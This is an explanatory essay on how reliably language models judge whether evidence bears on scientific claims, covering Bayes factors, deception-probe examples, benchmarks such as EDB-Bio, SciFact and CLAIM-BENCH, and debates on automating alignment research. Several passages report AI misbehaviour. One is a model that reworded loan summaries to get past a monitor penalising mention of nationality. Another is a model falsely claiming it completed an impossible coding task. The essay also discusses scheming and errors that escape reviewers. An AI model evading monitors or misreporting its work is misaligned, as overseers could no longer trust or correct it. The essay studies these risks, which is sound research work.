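# How reliably language models judge whether a result bears on a theoretical claim

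## What it means for a result to bear on a claim

A result bears on a claim when learning the result should change how probable the claim is. Scientists judge this whenever they cite an experiment in support of a theory, decide whether a failed replication matters, or tell a journal that an author's conclusions go beyond the data. Language models now make the same judgement when people use them to summarise a literature, review a manuscript or assist with research. A model can report an experiment accurately and still misjudge its bearing, for example by linking it to a theory with which it has no connection.

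Philosophers and statisticians have long studied what it means for a result to bear on a claim, mostly under the name of confirmation, and their definitions are precise enough to score a model's judgements against.

### The Bayes factor

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) distinguishes two senses of "confirm", firmness and relevance. Evidence confirms a claim in the firmness sense if the claim is more likely true than false given the evidence. It confirms a claim in the relevance sense if it raises the claim's probability, even if the claim remains unlikely. A positive test for a very rare disease confirms the diagnosis only in the relevance sense, since the patient may well still be healthy. Bearing on a claim is also a matter of relevance. A result bears on a claim if it changes the claim's probability, so it can count against a claim that remains nearly certain.

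More exactly, a result bears on a claim if the result is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false, or the reverse. The ratio of the two probabilities is the Bayes factor:

Bayes factor = P(result if the claim is true) ÷ P(result if the claim is false)

A factor above 1 favours the claim, a factor below 1 counts against it, and a factor of exactly 1 means that the result does not bear on it. To update a belief, a reader converts its probability p into odds, p ÷ (1 − p), so that 0.5 becomes odds of 1 and 0.9 becomes odds of 9. Then

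final odds = initial odds × Bayes factor

and dividing the final odds by one plus the final odds gives the new probability. Good (2003), in *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence*, writes the definition with an extra term for whatever the reader already takes for granted. That term matters a good deal for theoretical claims.

Much of the vocabulary comes from wartime codebreaking. In his 1985 survey *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good recounts how Alan Turing used such factors against German ciphers in 1941. The logarithm of the factor is called the weight of evidence. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the initial log-odds plus the weight of evidence equals the final log-odds. Turing measured this weight in decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the factor. A factor of 2 is about 3 decibans, a factor of 10 is exactly 10, and a factor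 of 20 is about 13. Good estimated that one deciban, a factor of about 5/4, is roughly the smallest weight of evidence a person can perceive.

Good illustrates the arithmetic with a die that is either fair or loaded to show a six one third of the time. Each six doubles the odds that the die is loaded, which adds 3 decibans. Every other face multiplies those odds by 4/5, which subtracts about 1 deciban. The weights from a series of throws can be added together because the throws meet a condition given in Good's *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors*. The pieces of evidence must be statistically independent both when the claim is true and when it is false. Two papers that analyse the same dataset do not meet this condition, so adding their weights counts some of the evidence twice.

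Other measures of support include the difference between the final and initial probabilities. Good rejects this measure because it treats a rise from 1/2 to 3/4 as equal to a rise from 3/4 to certainty. Several of the rival measures have defenders, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some arguments in the philosophy of science depend on the choice of measure. The measures agree on whether a result raises or lowers the probability of a claim and differ only on how much. A standard for judging relevance and direction is therefore less open to dispute than a standard for judging strength.

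### Relevance, direction, strength and scope

Weighing a result involves deciding whether it is relevant to the claim, which way it points, how strongly, and how broad a claim it bears on. A fully invented example, figures included, shows how each judgment can go wrong. The claim is that a certain probe detects deception by a language model. A probe is a small classifier applied to a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes between input and output. A reader considers three studies separately, starting each time from a probability of 0.5 that the claim is true.

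| Result | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Bayes factor | Weight (decibans) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The probe separates lies from honest answers on one test set | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | +1.8 | 0.60 |
| The model lies more often under pressure | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| A small study finds no significant difference in probe scores between lies and honest answers | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.74 | −1.3 | 0.42 |

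The finding about pressure concerns deception, and perhaps the same model that the probe reads, but it doesn't bear on the claim because the model would respond to pressure in the same way whether or not the probe worked. Treating such a result as evidence for or against the claim is overclaimed relevance. One check is to imagine the opposite result, because if a result supports a claim, its absence has to count against the claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a forensic psychiatrist who takes a child's report of abuse as evidence of the father's guilt, and who would have taken a denial as evidence of guilt too. The two answers can't both support the accusation. A reader can apply the check before there are any data, since the expected weight of evidence for a true claim is positive unless the experiment is irrelevant to it, a result that Good attributes to Turing.

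The null result from the small study counts against the claim, because a useless probe would produce it more often than a working one. It would be a direction error to read it as support, or to read the successful test as evidence against the claim. Someone can read evidence correctly and still be misled by it. When the total weight of a body of evidence follows a normal distribution, its standard deviation in decibans is close to three times the square root of its expected value. Evidence with an expected weight of 9 decibans in favour of the truth therefore has a standard deviation of about 9, and favours the falsehood roughly one time in six. Good calls this "perhaps the most terrifying theorem in mathematics". A model that correctly reports which way such evidence points has made no mistake, even if the claim it favours turns out to be false.

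The strength of a result as evidence depends on how probable it is if the claim is true and how probable it is if the claim is false, and the second is easier to forget. The successful test adds only 1.8 decibans because, although a working probe would pass it nine times in ten, a probe that had learned something else, such as the phrasing of prompts that ask for lies, would pass it six times in ten. The small null study is weak evidence against the claim because a study with so few cases would probably miss a real effect. If a large study had produced the same null result, with a probability of 0.1 if the claim is true and 0.95 if it is false, the reader's probability for the claim would have ended near 0.10. If the successful test and the small null study are independent, their weights sum to about 0.4 decibans and the reader's probability ends at 0.525. A tally of one study for and one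 against would miss that the successful test weighs slightly more.

Scope also matters, because the successful test used one set of lies, whereas the claim is about deception in general. Suppose the reader also considers the narrower claim that the probe detects lies of the kind in the test set, and gives it a prior probability of 0.75. Suppose the test result has a probability of 0.9 if this narrow claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. The Bayes factor is then 3, or 4.8 decibans, and the probability of the narrow claim rises to 0.90, while that of the broad claim rises only from 0.50 to 0.60. The broad claim gains less because, even if it is false, there is a 0.5 probability that the probe detects this kind of lie, in which case it is as likely to pass the test as a true deception detector. A reader who credits the broad claim with the narrow claim's gain makes a scope error, which means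 treating a result as if it had tested a broader claim than it did.

Varied evidence supports a broad claim more strongly than similar pieces of evidence do. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, finding a gene in tigers and elephants is stronger evidence that all mammals carry it than finding it in tigers and lions. Evidence that supports a general claim does not always support each of its instances. If one company reports higher revenue, it is more probable that every company in its sector did well, but it may be less probable that a particular rival did, because the company may have taken that rival's customers.

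### Auxiliary assumptions

Some claims can be checked almost directly by observation. *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (Quine, 1951) gives the example of the claim that there are brick houses on Elm Street. Anyone who doubts it can go and look, and if there are none, most people will give up only that belief and a few related ones. Theoretical claims are tested less directly. They yield predictions only together with auxiliary assumptions about instruments, samples, background conditions and other theories, and when a prediction fails, the fault may lie with any of these or with the claim itself. The physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about his own field early in the twentieth century. He wrote that the experiment "does not designate which one" of the hypotheses "should be changed" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*). Quine extended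 the point to all knowledge, arguing that our statements about the world are tested against experience "only as a corporate body".

Astronomers have had to choose between giving up a theory and giving up another assumption after a prediction failed. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, they kept the theory and dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. They also tried to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit by postulating another planet, Vulcan, but it does not exist. General relativity eventually explained the anomaly. Neither failed prediction showed which assumption to give up.

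The claim about the probe also depends on assumptions of this kind, and here they are hard to verify. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, ask how researchers know that the cases they label as deceptive involve strategic deception, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. Some of these cases may be reflexes instead. In one experiment they discuss, a model learned to summarise the loan applications of certain nationalities in more critical language, which got past a monitor that penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model may have planned the concealment, or it may just have picked up a habit of wording. A model told to play a deceitful character may only be following instructions. A prompt meant to induce lying may instead make the model believe the false statement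 it gives. If the labels are wrong in any of these ways, a probe could fail the test and still be a good detector of strategic deception, or pass it by detecting something else.

How much the claim should suffer from a failed test depends on how far the reader trusts the labels. The psychologist Samuel Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, uses a formula from the philosopher Michael Strevens to divide the blame. Let h be the claim and a the auxiliary assumption, and suppose that the two together rule out a certain result, which matters only because it refutes that combination. Once the result is in,

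new P(h) = P(h) × [1 − P(a given h)] ÷ [1 − P(a given h) × P(h)]

Suppose the probe fails a large and careful test, and two readers both start with a credence of 0.5 in the claim. A reader who is 90 per cent sure of the labels ends at 0.09. A sceptic who suspects that most of the cases are role-play, and is only 30 per cent sure of the labels, ends at 0.41. The failure carries a weight of −10 decibans for the first reader and about −1.5 for the sceptic. For someone who gave the labels no credence, it would not bear on the claim at all. None of these readers has reasoned badly. They disagree about how much the failure bears on the claim because they disagree about the labels.

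Philosophers dispute how much such calculations settle. Strevens (2001), in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses*, argues that the standard Bayesian solution begs the question against those who think the problem of distributing blame has no solution, and he offers his own account instead. Still, an auxiliary assumption that a reader adopts purely to rescue a theory will usually have a low probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the dispute over whether light consists of waves or particles. Defenders of the particle theory could rework their other assumptions to accommodate diffraction, which the wave theory had already explained, but this counted as repair work and earned the particle theory no credit. Competent readers can therefore disagree, within limits, about how a result bears on a claim, and a language model that departs from one expert's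 verdict has not necessarily made an error.

### Entailment labels and scores

Scientific entailment tasks replace this graded relation with three labels. The model labels a claim as supported, refuted or left undecided by a text. Logical entailment is the strongest support a claim can receive, and most results fall well short of it. On a strict reading, all three probe studies leave the claim undecided. A model could give that answer three times and score full marks without distinguishing the result that raises the claim's probability from the one that lowers it and the one that does neither. On a looser reading, the small null study "refutes" the claim, but a large and decisive failure would get the same label. The labels are quick to assign and simple to score, but a model can score highly on them while judging the strength of evidence poorly.

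Probabilities allow finer measures. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false claim as 0. Lower is better, and a model that scores above 0.25 has done worse than if it had given every claim a probability of 0.5. The score reflects both calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the claims prove true. For example, about seven in ten of the claims that a well-calibrated model puts at 0.7 should be true. Discrimination is the ability to rank true claims above false ones, whatever the exact probabilities. Its usual measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

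A model can separate true claims from false ones perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose half the claims in a set are true, and a model gives 0.2 to every true claim and 0.1 to every false one. Its AUROC is 1, but its Brier score is 0.325, worse than the 0.25 from a constant forecast of 0.5. That constant forecast is perfectly calibrated on this set, though it doesn't distinguish true claims from false ones at all. EDB-Bio, a biology benchmark that Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, uses all of these measures, along with weights of evidence in decibans.

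Often, though, no later outcome settles the matter, and the only standard is what experts think. Experts differ. Good warned that nobody can confidently combine the weights that different jurors give to evidence, since one may overestimate the same piece that another underestimates. Studies that rely on human ratings therefore need to report how well the raters agree, and raw percentages overstate this when one answer is much more common than the other. Two raters who each mark 90 per cent of results as relevant, at random, will agree on 82 per cent of them. Chance-corrected agreement, of which Cohen's kappa is the best-known version, takes this into account:

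kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means the raters agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 means perfect agreement. For these two raters, an observed agreement of 85 per cent gives a kappa of only 0.17.

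## Three views on how far models can be trusted to weigh evidence

Researchers agree that language models make mistakes when weighing evidence, but disagree about where the mistakes come from and whether training can remove them. Supporters of the elicitation view think that models already have most of the ability to weigh evidence but express it badly. Elicitation means getting a model to use an ability it already has. Supporters of the shortcut view think that models match topics and recall what usually turns out to be true, so a correct verdict may not rest on the evidence at all. Supporters of the supervision view argue that, whatever the models can do, the people checking them can't tell good judgements from bad ones well enough in the cases that matter most.

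### The elicitation view

Much of the support for this view comes from the benchmark EDB-Bio. Each item contains a biological hypothesis, for example that a certain drug raises the activity of a certain gene in a line of cancer cells, and up to 16 results from related experiments. The model states the probability that the hypothesis is true. Igoe and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two frontier models that already have successors. Given one true hypothesis and one false one, each model assigned the higher probability to the true one about three times in four. But the stated probabilities were too low overall, so the models' Brier scores were no better than if they had always answered 0.5.

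A fixed mathematical adjustment to the stated probabilities corrected most of the miscalibration without changing the ranking, but fitting it required hypotheses with known answers. Igoe and colleagues also trained a smaller open model to forecast, which improved both its calibration and its ranking.

Similar evidence exists for arguments. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains short texts that defend a position in philosophy, decision theory, AI safety and other fields, critiques of each text, and expert ratings of how well each critique succeeds. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a post from August 2026, researchers trained a fairly small model, Qwen 3.6-27B, on a few hundred of these ratings and closed about half of the gap between it and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8. On one set of test items, the share of model-written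 critiques that the model scored at 0.9 or more, even though the expert considered them close to worthless, fell from 29 per cent of such critiques to zero after training. The researchers conclude that models "seem pretty under-elicited on conceptual reasoning".

A few hundred ratings seem too few to teach a model how to assess philosophical arguments from scratch. The model may already have been able to do much of this and learned to apply it, or it may have learned to recognise writing styles. Cooper and colleagues warn that the model-written critiques in their dataset are disproportionately weak, while the long critiques they wrote themselves are almost always strong, so a judge could score well by recognising style alone. The trained model kept its advantage on reworded critiques, which makes memorised phrasing an unlikely explanation, though some superficial cues could survive rewording.

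Training can improve a judgement only if there is some way to tell good judgements from bad ones. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argues that there is in empirical research. The easiest work to evaluate is what he calls "number go up", where the only question is whether a metric improved. In "normal science", evaluators ask fuzzier questions, such as whether an experiment was well conducted and whether a hypothesis fits the data. Scientists have still made steady progress and reached broad consensus on many such questions. Carlsmith credits this to experiments that keep testing ideas against new data and to formal methods such as mathematical proof. Disputes are harder to resolve where these are weaker, as in economics or in theoretical physics without testable predictions.

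Carlsmith thinks that much alignment research, meaning research on making AI systems behave as intended, is normal science in this sense. He cites an experiment in which models became broadly misaligned after researchers trained them on insecure code. People can disagree about what such a result implies, but their interpretations often make further predictions. AI researchers can test these quickly because they have direct access to a model's behaviour and internals, so on his account they tend to discover mistaken judgements about what a result shows. Carlsmith is hopeful about AIs' ability even where experiments offer little help. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, an essay from January 2026, he expects suitably advanced AIs to eventually become capable of such philosophy by default, and he treats getting them to do it as another elicitation problem.

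### The shortcut view

A model could correctly call a claim well supported without having a good reason, just as someone can read the right time off a stopped clock. Its answer might depend only on the claim having appeared in its training data, or on the claim sharing words with the experiment it is shown. A benchmark that scores only verdicts will still mark the answer correct.

In *Experiments or Outcomes?*, Mohammadi, Gaur and Ferraro (2026) asked five models whether scientific claims were feasible, which roughly means consistent with what is known and open to experimental test. The models saw a claim by itself, with descriptions of the experiments from its source paper, with the outcomes of those experiments, or with both. GPT-5.1 was right 68 per cent of the time when it saw only the claim and 66 per cent when it also saw the experiments and outcomes. Adding both changed no model's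 accuracy by more than about four percentage points.

Descriptions of experiments without their outcomes should have had little effect on the models' verdicts, because they give a reader very little to update on. GPT-5.1's accuracy barely changed, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 67 to 53 per cent, and to 48 per cent when it saw only half of the descriptions. On a second dataset, in which the published literature supports every statement, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 79 to 98 per cent when it saw descriptions without outcomes. This rise, together with GPT-4o's lower accuracy on the mixed claims, is what one would expect if merely seeing an experiment on the right topic made the model more inclined to say yes.

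Mohammadi and colleagues draw a similar conclusion. They think models give too much weight to overlap in wording or topic, even when the dose, endpoint or controls don't match the claim. In their example, a trial of several litres of water a day would not test the claim that one extra glass a day lowers blood pressure. They also think that models rarely ask whether the evidence tests the claim, and that models given only part of the evidence commit to that part. These are overclaimed relevance and scope errors. The accuracy figures show that models could score respectably on this task without any evidence, but they don't establish the whole diagnosis. A stable average can hide verdicts that changed in both directions, and newer models have replaced all five that the study tested.

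Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, make the more philosophical version of the case. They studied agents, models that use tools over many steps, on tasks such as identifying an unknown molecule. By their count, agents ignored evidence they had gathered in 68 per cent of the recorded runs analysed and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26 per cent. They contrast this with DENDRAL, a 1965 program that inferred molecular structures by generating candidates and eliminating those that did not match the data, in steps that anyone could inspect. They argue that when an agent reaches a correct answer while ignoring contrary evidence, its reliability on new problems is unknown, and the resulting knowledge "cannot be justified by the process that generated it".

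The agents studied by Ríos-García and colleagues did not consistently produce right answers. This partly answers the objection that a process which does so is justification enough, however untidy its steps. In two of the fields that required agents to form and test hypotheses, the chance of succeeding on every one of four to six attempts at a task was below 5 per cent. They also note that human scientists work under peer review, replication and the threat of a damaged reputation, which catch some individual errors. The agents had no such checks. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all well behind the current frontier, so the percentages may be out of date even if the argument is not.

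Models may still be able to learn to weigh evidence. Ríos-García and colleagues found that the scaffold, the software that prompts a model and connects it to tools, made little difference to performance, and they expect progress to come from training the models. They want training to target the reasoning itself, whereas Igoe and colleagues rewarded only the final probability. If a model can get the reward through a shortcut, rewarding the answer may only make the model better at using that shortcut.

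### The supervision view

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that handing alignment research over to AI agents could produce safety assessments that look convincing but are badly wrong. They argue this could happen even if the models aren't scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. They begin by distinguishing between kinds of task.

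A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about it. A task is hard to supervise when it is fuzzy and human judgement about it is also systematically flawed. Labelling pictures is a fuzzy task that people can supervise, because they are very good at recognising a picture of a bus even though it is difficult to write down what makes it one.

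Bowkis and colleagues think that judging how a result bears on a claim about alignment often falls into this last group. Researchers can't put an advanced AI in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does, so they have to measure proxies, such as its answers on honesty tests or the readings of a probe. They then have to decide how much these reveal about the property they care about. Dividing the work into smaller questions helps only up to a point, because somebody still has to judge those questions. One might be how relevant an experiment on a model organism (a model deliberately given a flaw for study) is to whether a new and more capable model is scheming.

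Bowkis and colleagues cite the luminiferous aether, the supposed medium for light waves, as evidence that such judgements can go wrong collectively. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it, and gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Later work exposed the physicists' mistake, but psychologists correct their errors less effectively because their hypotheses are harder to verify. In alignment, an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone discovers the error. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes this as a trade-off in which the most direct feedback is often the least safe to collect.

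The argument also explains why human approval does not show that a model's judgement is correct. Training on human feedback rewards work that looks right to the people rating it. On clear-cut tasks, this is nearly the same as rewarding work that is right. On tasks that are hard to supervise, training removes the errors that raters notice and leaves those they miss. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model makes 100 mistaken judgements of relevance, of which reviewers would notice 80, and that training eliminates 75 of those 80 and none of the others. The model now makes only 25 mistakes, but reviewers notice just 5 of them and so will think it makes a fifth as many as it does. The share of mistakes they miss has risen from a fifth to four fifths.

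Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons to expect hidden errors. Models may make mistakes that no human colleague would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test. Agents may also produce more research than people can review carefully, or rely on arguments that people can't follow. Combining many judgements that share the same errors is a separate problem.

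They also argue that models' success at some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, shows little about tasks on which human feedback misleads. They therefore reject the common, optimistic view that this success is a sign that training on checkable problems also helps with uncheckable ones. Readers can reliably tell good writing from bad, so developers could train for it directly.

Fewer measurements support the supervision view than the other two. Bowkis and colleagues cite failures of current models, including GPT-5.5 falsely reporting in 29 per cent of samples that it had completed an impossible coding task. These failures support the part of the argument that says models produce work that looks better than it is. But because people caught them, they don't show that such errors get past careful reviewers.

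Carlsmith accepts a narrower version of this worry, limited mainly to what he calls conceptual research, where evaluators can't use experiments or formal methods and must rely on thinking and arguing. His main examples are philosophy and forecasts of the distant future. He classifies work by how people can evaluate it, not by how it was produced. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but he doesn't count it as conceptual research because it made predictions that others could test. Without such tests, disagreements last a long time, and he thinks this makes relying on human evaluation riskier.

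The two accounts classify the interpretation of an experiment differently. Carlsmith thinks it is usually part of normal science, because new experiments can test rival interpretations. Bowkis and colleagues count drawing conclusions from a research paper as a fuzzy task, and think that in alignment the decisive experiment often can't be run safely. The accounts are closer on the final judgement that a system is safe. Carlsmith grants that this is at least partly conceptual, since it means "stitching together diverse sources of empirical evidence into an accurate risk assessment".

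He is more hopeful about what to do next. If AI systems could do empirical alignment research as well as the best human experts, he argues, they could run many experiments on methods of checking. For example, researchers might keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other fields could recover them with the model's help. When people can't evaluate an answer directly, they can also examine the process that produced it, as someone might trust a textbook because of who wrote and reviewed it. That requires evidence about how a model's behaviour carries over from work people can check to work they can't.

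### Where the views part

The elicitation and shortcut views make different predictions about what happens when the evidence changes but the claim does not. Suppose a researcher reverses an experiment's result, or replaces it with a result on the same topic that has no bearing on the claim. If models have the ability to weigh evidence, their probabilities should move in the opposite direction in the first case and not move in the second, even if the size of the changes is wrong. If models rely on shortcuts, their verdicts should stay close to those they would give without seeing the result, or move just as much for the irrelevant result. Cases where the data contradict the answer a model would give from its training alone are the most informative, because otherwise recall and reasoning lead to the same answer.

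The evidence so far conflicts. Every model that Igoe and colleagues tested on EDB-Bio became more confident in the correct answer as it received more results, which recall of the hypothesis alone would not explain. Mohammadi and colleagues found that giving models complete evidence hardly helped on the mixed claims. The materials may explain some of the difference. EDB-Bio presents each result in a standard format with its size or statistical significance, whereas Mohammadi and colleagues supplied summaries extracted from papers, which leave more for the model to work out. Neither outcome would refute the supervision view, because the researchers in both studies already had the correct labels for the claims they used.

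The views also differ on whether training carries over to new fields. When Igoe and colleagues trained a model on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, its calibration carried over but its ability to rank hypotheses did not. The calibration may have carried over partly because half of the hypotheses in every area were true. The elicitation view would have much stronger support if a model trained to weigh evidence in several fields then ranked hypotheses better in a new one. If gains keep failing to carry over to new fields, training more likely taught the model facts and regularities about a subject, as the shortcut view would suggest.

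Bowkis and colleagues consider the crucial step to be the move from tasks that people can check to tasks that they can't. A developer might train a model to predict the outcomes of existing honesty tests, hoping that it learns to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the training may not help, and nobody could tell from the model's predictions. Bowkis and colleagues propose studying the problem on tasks that experts can judge and novices can't, or on research completed after a model's training data ends. For example, developers could train a model using only novices' feedback. It would count against the supervision view if experts also found that the model's judgements had improved, and strongly in favour if the novices' approval rose but the experts' marks did not.

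That test depends on the experts being right, which is disputed. Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue that people can evaluate arguments more reliably than conclusions. Philosophers still disagree about utilitarianism, the theory that one should do whatever produces the most good overall. But they can agree that an objection about infinite amounts of good is nearly irrelevant to someone who has explicitly limited the theory to finite cases. They can judge whether the objection bears on the theory without settling whether utilitarianism is true.

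The same group has since measured how far experts agree. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026), four to six people independently rated each of about 50 arguments, then spent seven to eight hours in total discussing them. On arguments with more than one rater, people agreed with each other more than they agreed with models. From the remaining noise in the ratings, the researchers estimate that an ideal judge would score about 85 out of 100 on the dataset. The best models were still well below this in August 2026, so they have room to improve before disagreement among experts limits their scores. However, one researcher, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments, so a model that matches the ratings mostly matches one person's judgment.

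Agreement among experts can't answer the objection from Bowkis and colleagues, because experts who share a bias will also agree. Nineteenth-century physicists would have scored well on any measure of agreement about the aether. A better test would record experts' judgements of how results bear on an open claim, then check those judgements once later experiments have settled it. If the judgements prove accurate, expert opinion is a reasonable standard for models on questions of that kind. But if the experts agreed confidently and erred in the same direction, a model trained to match them will have learned the same error. The test works only for claims that will eventually be settled, and only when it is safe to wait.

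## Matching evidence to claims when both are supplied

The task is easiest when a model is given both a claim and a text and asked whether the text supports the claim, because it doesn't have to find the right study or decide how far the study should change anyone's mind. Computer scientists have built many test sets in this form, and on one of them the best models of 2026 come close to human scores. How much that result shows about the models' judgment depends on where the false claims came from and what the labels record.

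### SciFact and its labels

Many of these test sets follow the pattern of SciFact, a collection of 1,409 mostly biomedical claims that Wadden, Lin and colleagues introduced in *Fact or Fiction* (2020). Annotators read sentences in which one paper cited another and restated the finding described there as a single checkable statement, without seeing the cited abstract. Authors mostly cite papers that support them, so this method yields few contradictions. To add more, an expert in language processing wrote negated versions of some claims, avoiding giveaway words such as "not".

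Other annotators then read each claim beside the cited abstract and chose one of three labels: supports, refutes or no information. For the first two, they also marked a rationale, the smallest set of sentences that an expert could reasonably take to imply the claim. A label describes only how one abstract relates to one claim, since determining whether the claim is true would take a systematic review. Annotators agreed well, with a kappa of 0.75 on labels and 0.71 on rationale sentences.

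Wadden and colleagues' system, which used language models far smaller than today's, labelled roughly 70 per cent of pairs correctly when given the right abstracts. Some of its mistakes involved the direction of an effect. For example, one claim was that a certain protein makes tumours less aggressive, and the abstract reported that removing the protein slowed tumour growth. The system failed to label this result as refuting the claim.

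Researchers still draw test data from SciFact, as in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026). *SciFact-Open* (2022) keeps SciFact's labels but requires systems to search a larger collection for the evidence. A high score from a current model on the original set would be hard to interpret, because the claims and labels have been public since 2020 and the model may have seen them in training.

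A smaller and newer test offers the same three choices. Curtis, Dzhaman and colleagues, in *Humans vs. LLMs on Open Domain Scientific Claim Verification*, a workshop paper from December 2025, took 138 claims from fact-checking sites and science news and paired each with an abstract. They compared five models with 23 college students, using a score called F1. It combines precision, the share of the answers given that are right, with recall, the share of the right answers found:

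F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

With no worked examples in its prompt, GPT-4 scored 0.87 on abstracts that supported their claim and 0.61 on abstracts that refuted it. The students scored 0.66 and 0.53. Only 28 abstracts refuted their claim, so the scores for refutation are rough. All five models are now old. The models also judged whether each claim was true without seeing any abstract, and GPT-4o was right 90 per cent of the time. A model that can identify a true claim without the abstract can often label the abstract correctly by guessing that it supports the claim.

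### Shortcuts in the wording of claims

The wording of a claim can also reveal its label. If the people who write false claims favour certain phrases, a model can learn those phrases and ignore the evidence. The usual check is to train a model on the claims and labels alone. Wadden and colleagues did this, and their model chose the right label 44.5 per cent of the time. The most common label covered 41 per cent of the claims in that part of the dataset, so the wording seemed to reveal little. But *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) reports a similar experiment in which a model trained only on SciFact's claims did much better than either guessing at random or always choosing the most common label.

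The wording of false claims can still give them away when a language model writes them. For the SCINLP dataset, Maab and Yamagishi (2026, *Pushing the Frontiers of Scientific Fact-Checking*) had GPT-4 extract claims from papers on language processing and write contradictory versions. They told it to avoid words like "not", but one of the refuted claims they print as an example contains "not effective". They take the low accuracy of models that saw only the claims as a sign that the wording gives little away. However, those models weren't trained on the dataset and had no chance to learn which phrases go with which label, so the result doesn't rule out giveaways.

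Another option is to collect false claims that people have actually made. *Robust Claim Verification Through Fact Detection* (2024) describes HealthVer, a set of real-world claims about COVID-19, as more challenging than datasets whose contradicted claims are just negations.

### Finding the evidence in a whole paper

SciFact abstracts are only a few sentences long. For the CLAIM-BENCH benchmark, described in *Can AI Validate Science?*, Javaji, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave models whole AI papers and asked them to extract the claims and the evidence for each (evidence linking). Four PhD students chose 100 papers from 2024, none longer than 20 pages or heavily mathematical, and marked the claims and the passages that bore on them. The evaluation covered more than 300 claim-evidence pairs.

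Precision is the share of a model's extracted passages that the annotators also marked, and recall is the share of the annotators' passages that the model found. The table gives each model's best results across three ways of prompting.

| Model | Claims: precision | Claims: recall | Claims: F1 | Evidence: precision | Evidence: recall | Evidence: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
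| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Gemini-Exp-1114 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| LLaMA-70B | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.35 |

The six models identified claims more precisely than evidence. Between 58 and 75 per cent of the passages they offered as evidence were ones the annotators had not marked. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

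Single-pass prompting, the simplest method, used one request for the claims, evidence and conclusions. Three-pass prompting used one request for the claims, a second for the evidence for all of them, and a third for the conclusions. One-by-one prompting used a separate request for each claim. The two step-by-step methods helped most with long papers. LLaMA's recall with a single pass fell from about 0.60 on the shortest papers to 0.40 on the longest, but stayed between 0.76 and 0.78 with one-by-one prompting. Claude's recall with three passes was higher on long papers (0.85) than on short ones (0.72).

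The extra requests in one-by-one prompting raised GPT-4-Turbo's time from under 200 seconds for a single pass to about 500. LLaMA often took more than 1,200 seconds, while Claude stayed under 200 throughout. One-by-one prompting also produced many more links. Claude's total rose from 250 to 639, and some of these links joined passages more than 2,000 sentences apart. Javaji and colleagues warn that such distant links raise the risk of false matches.

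A model's score also depends on how much people agree about the right answer. When other annotators re-marked 30 of the papers, kappa was 0.66 for claims but only 0.30 for evidence. Javaji and colleagues attribute the lower figure partly to the fact that fewer than 0.3 per cent of sentences count as evidence. This makes chance agreement very high, so small differences lower kappa. They add that annotators often chose different but equally valid sentences.

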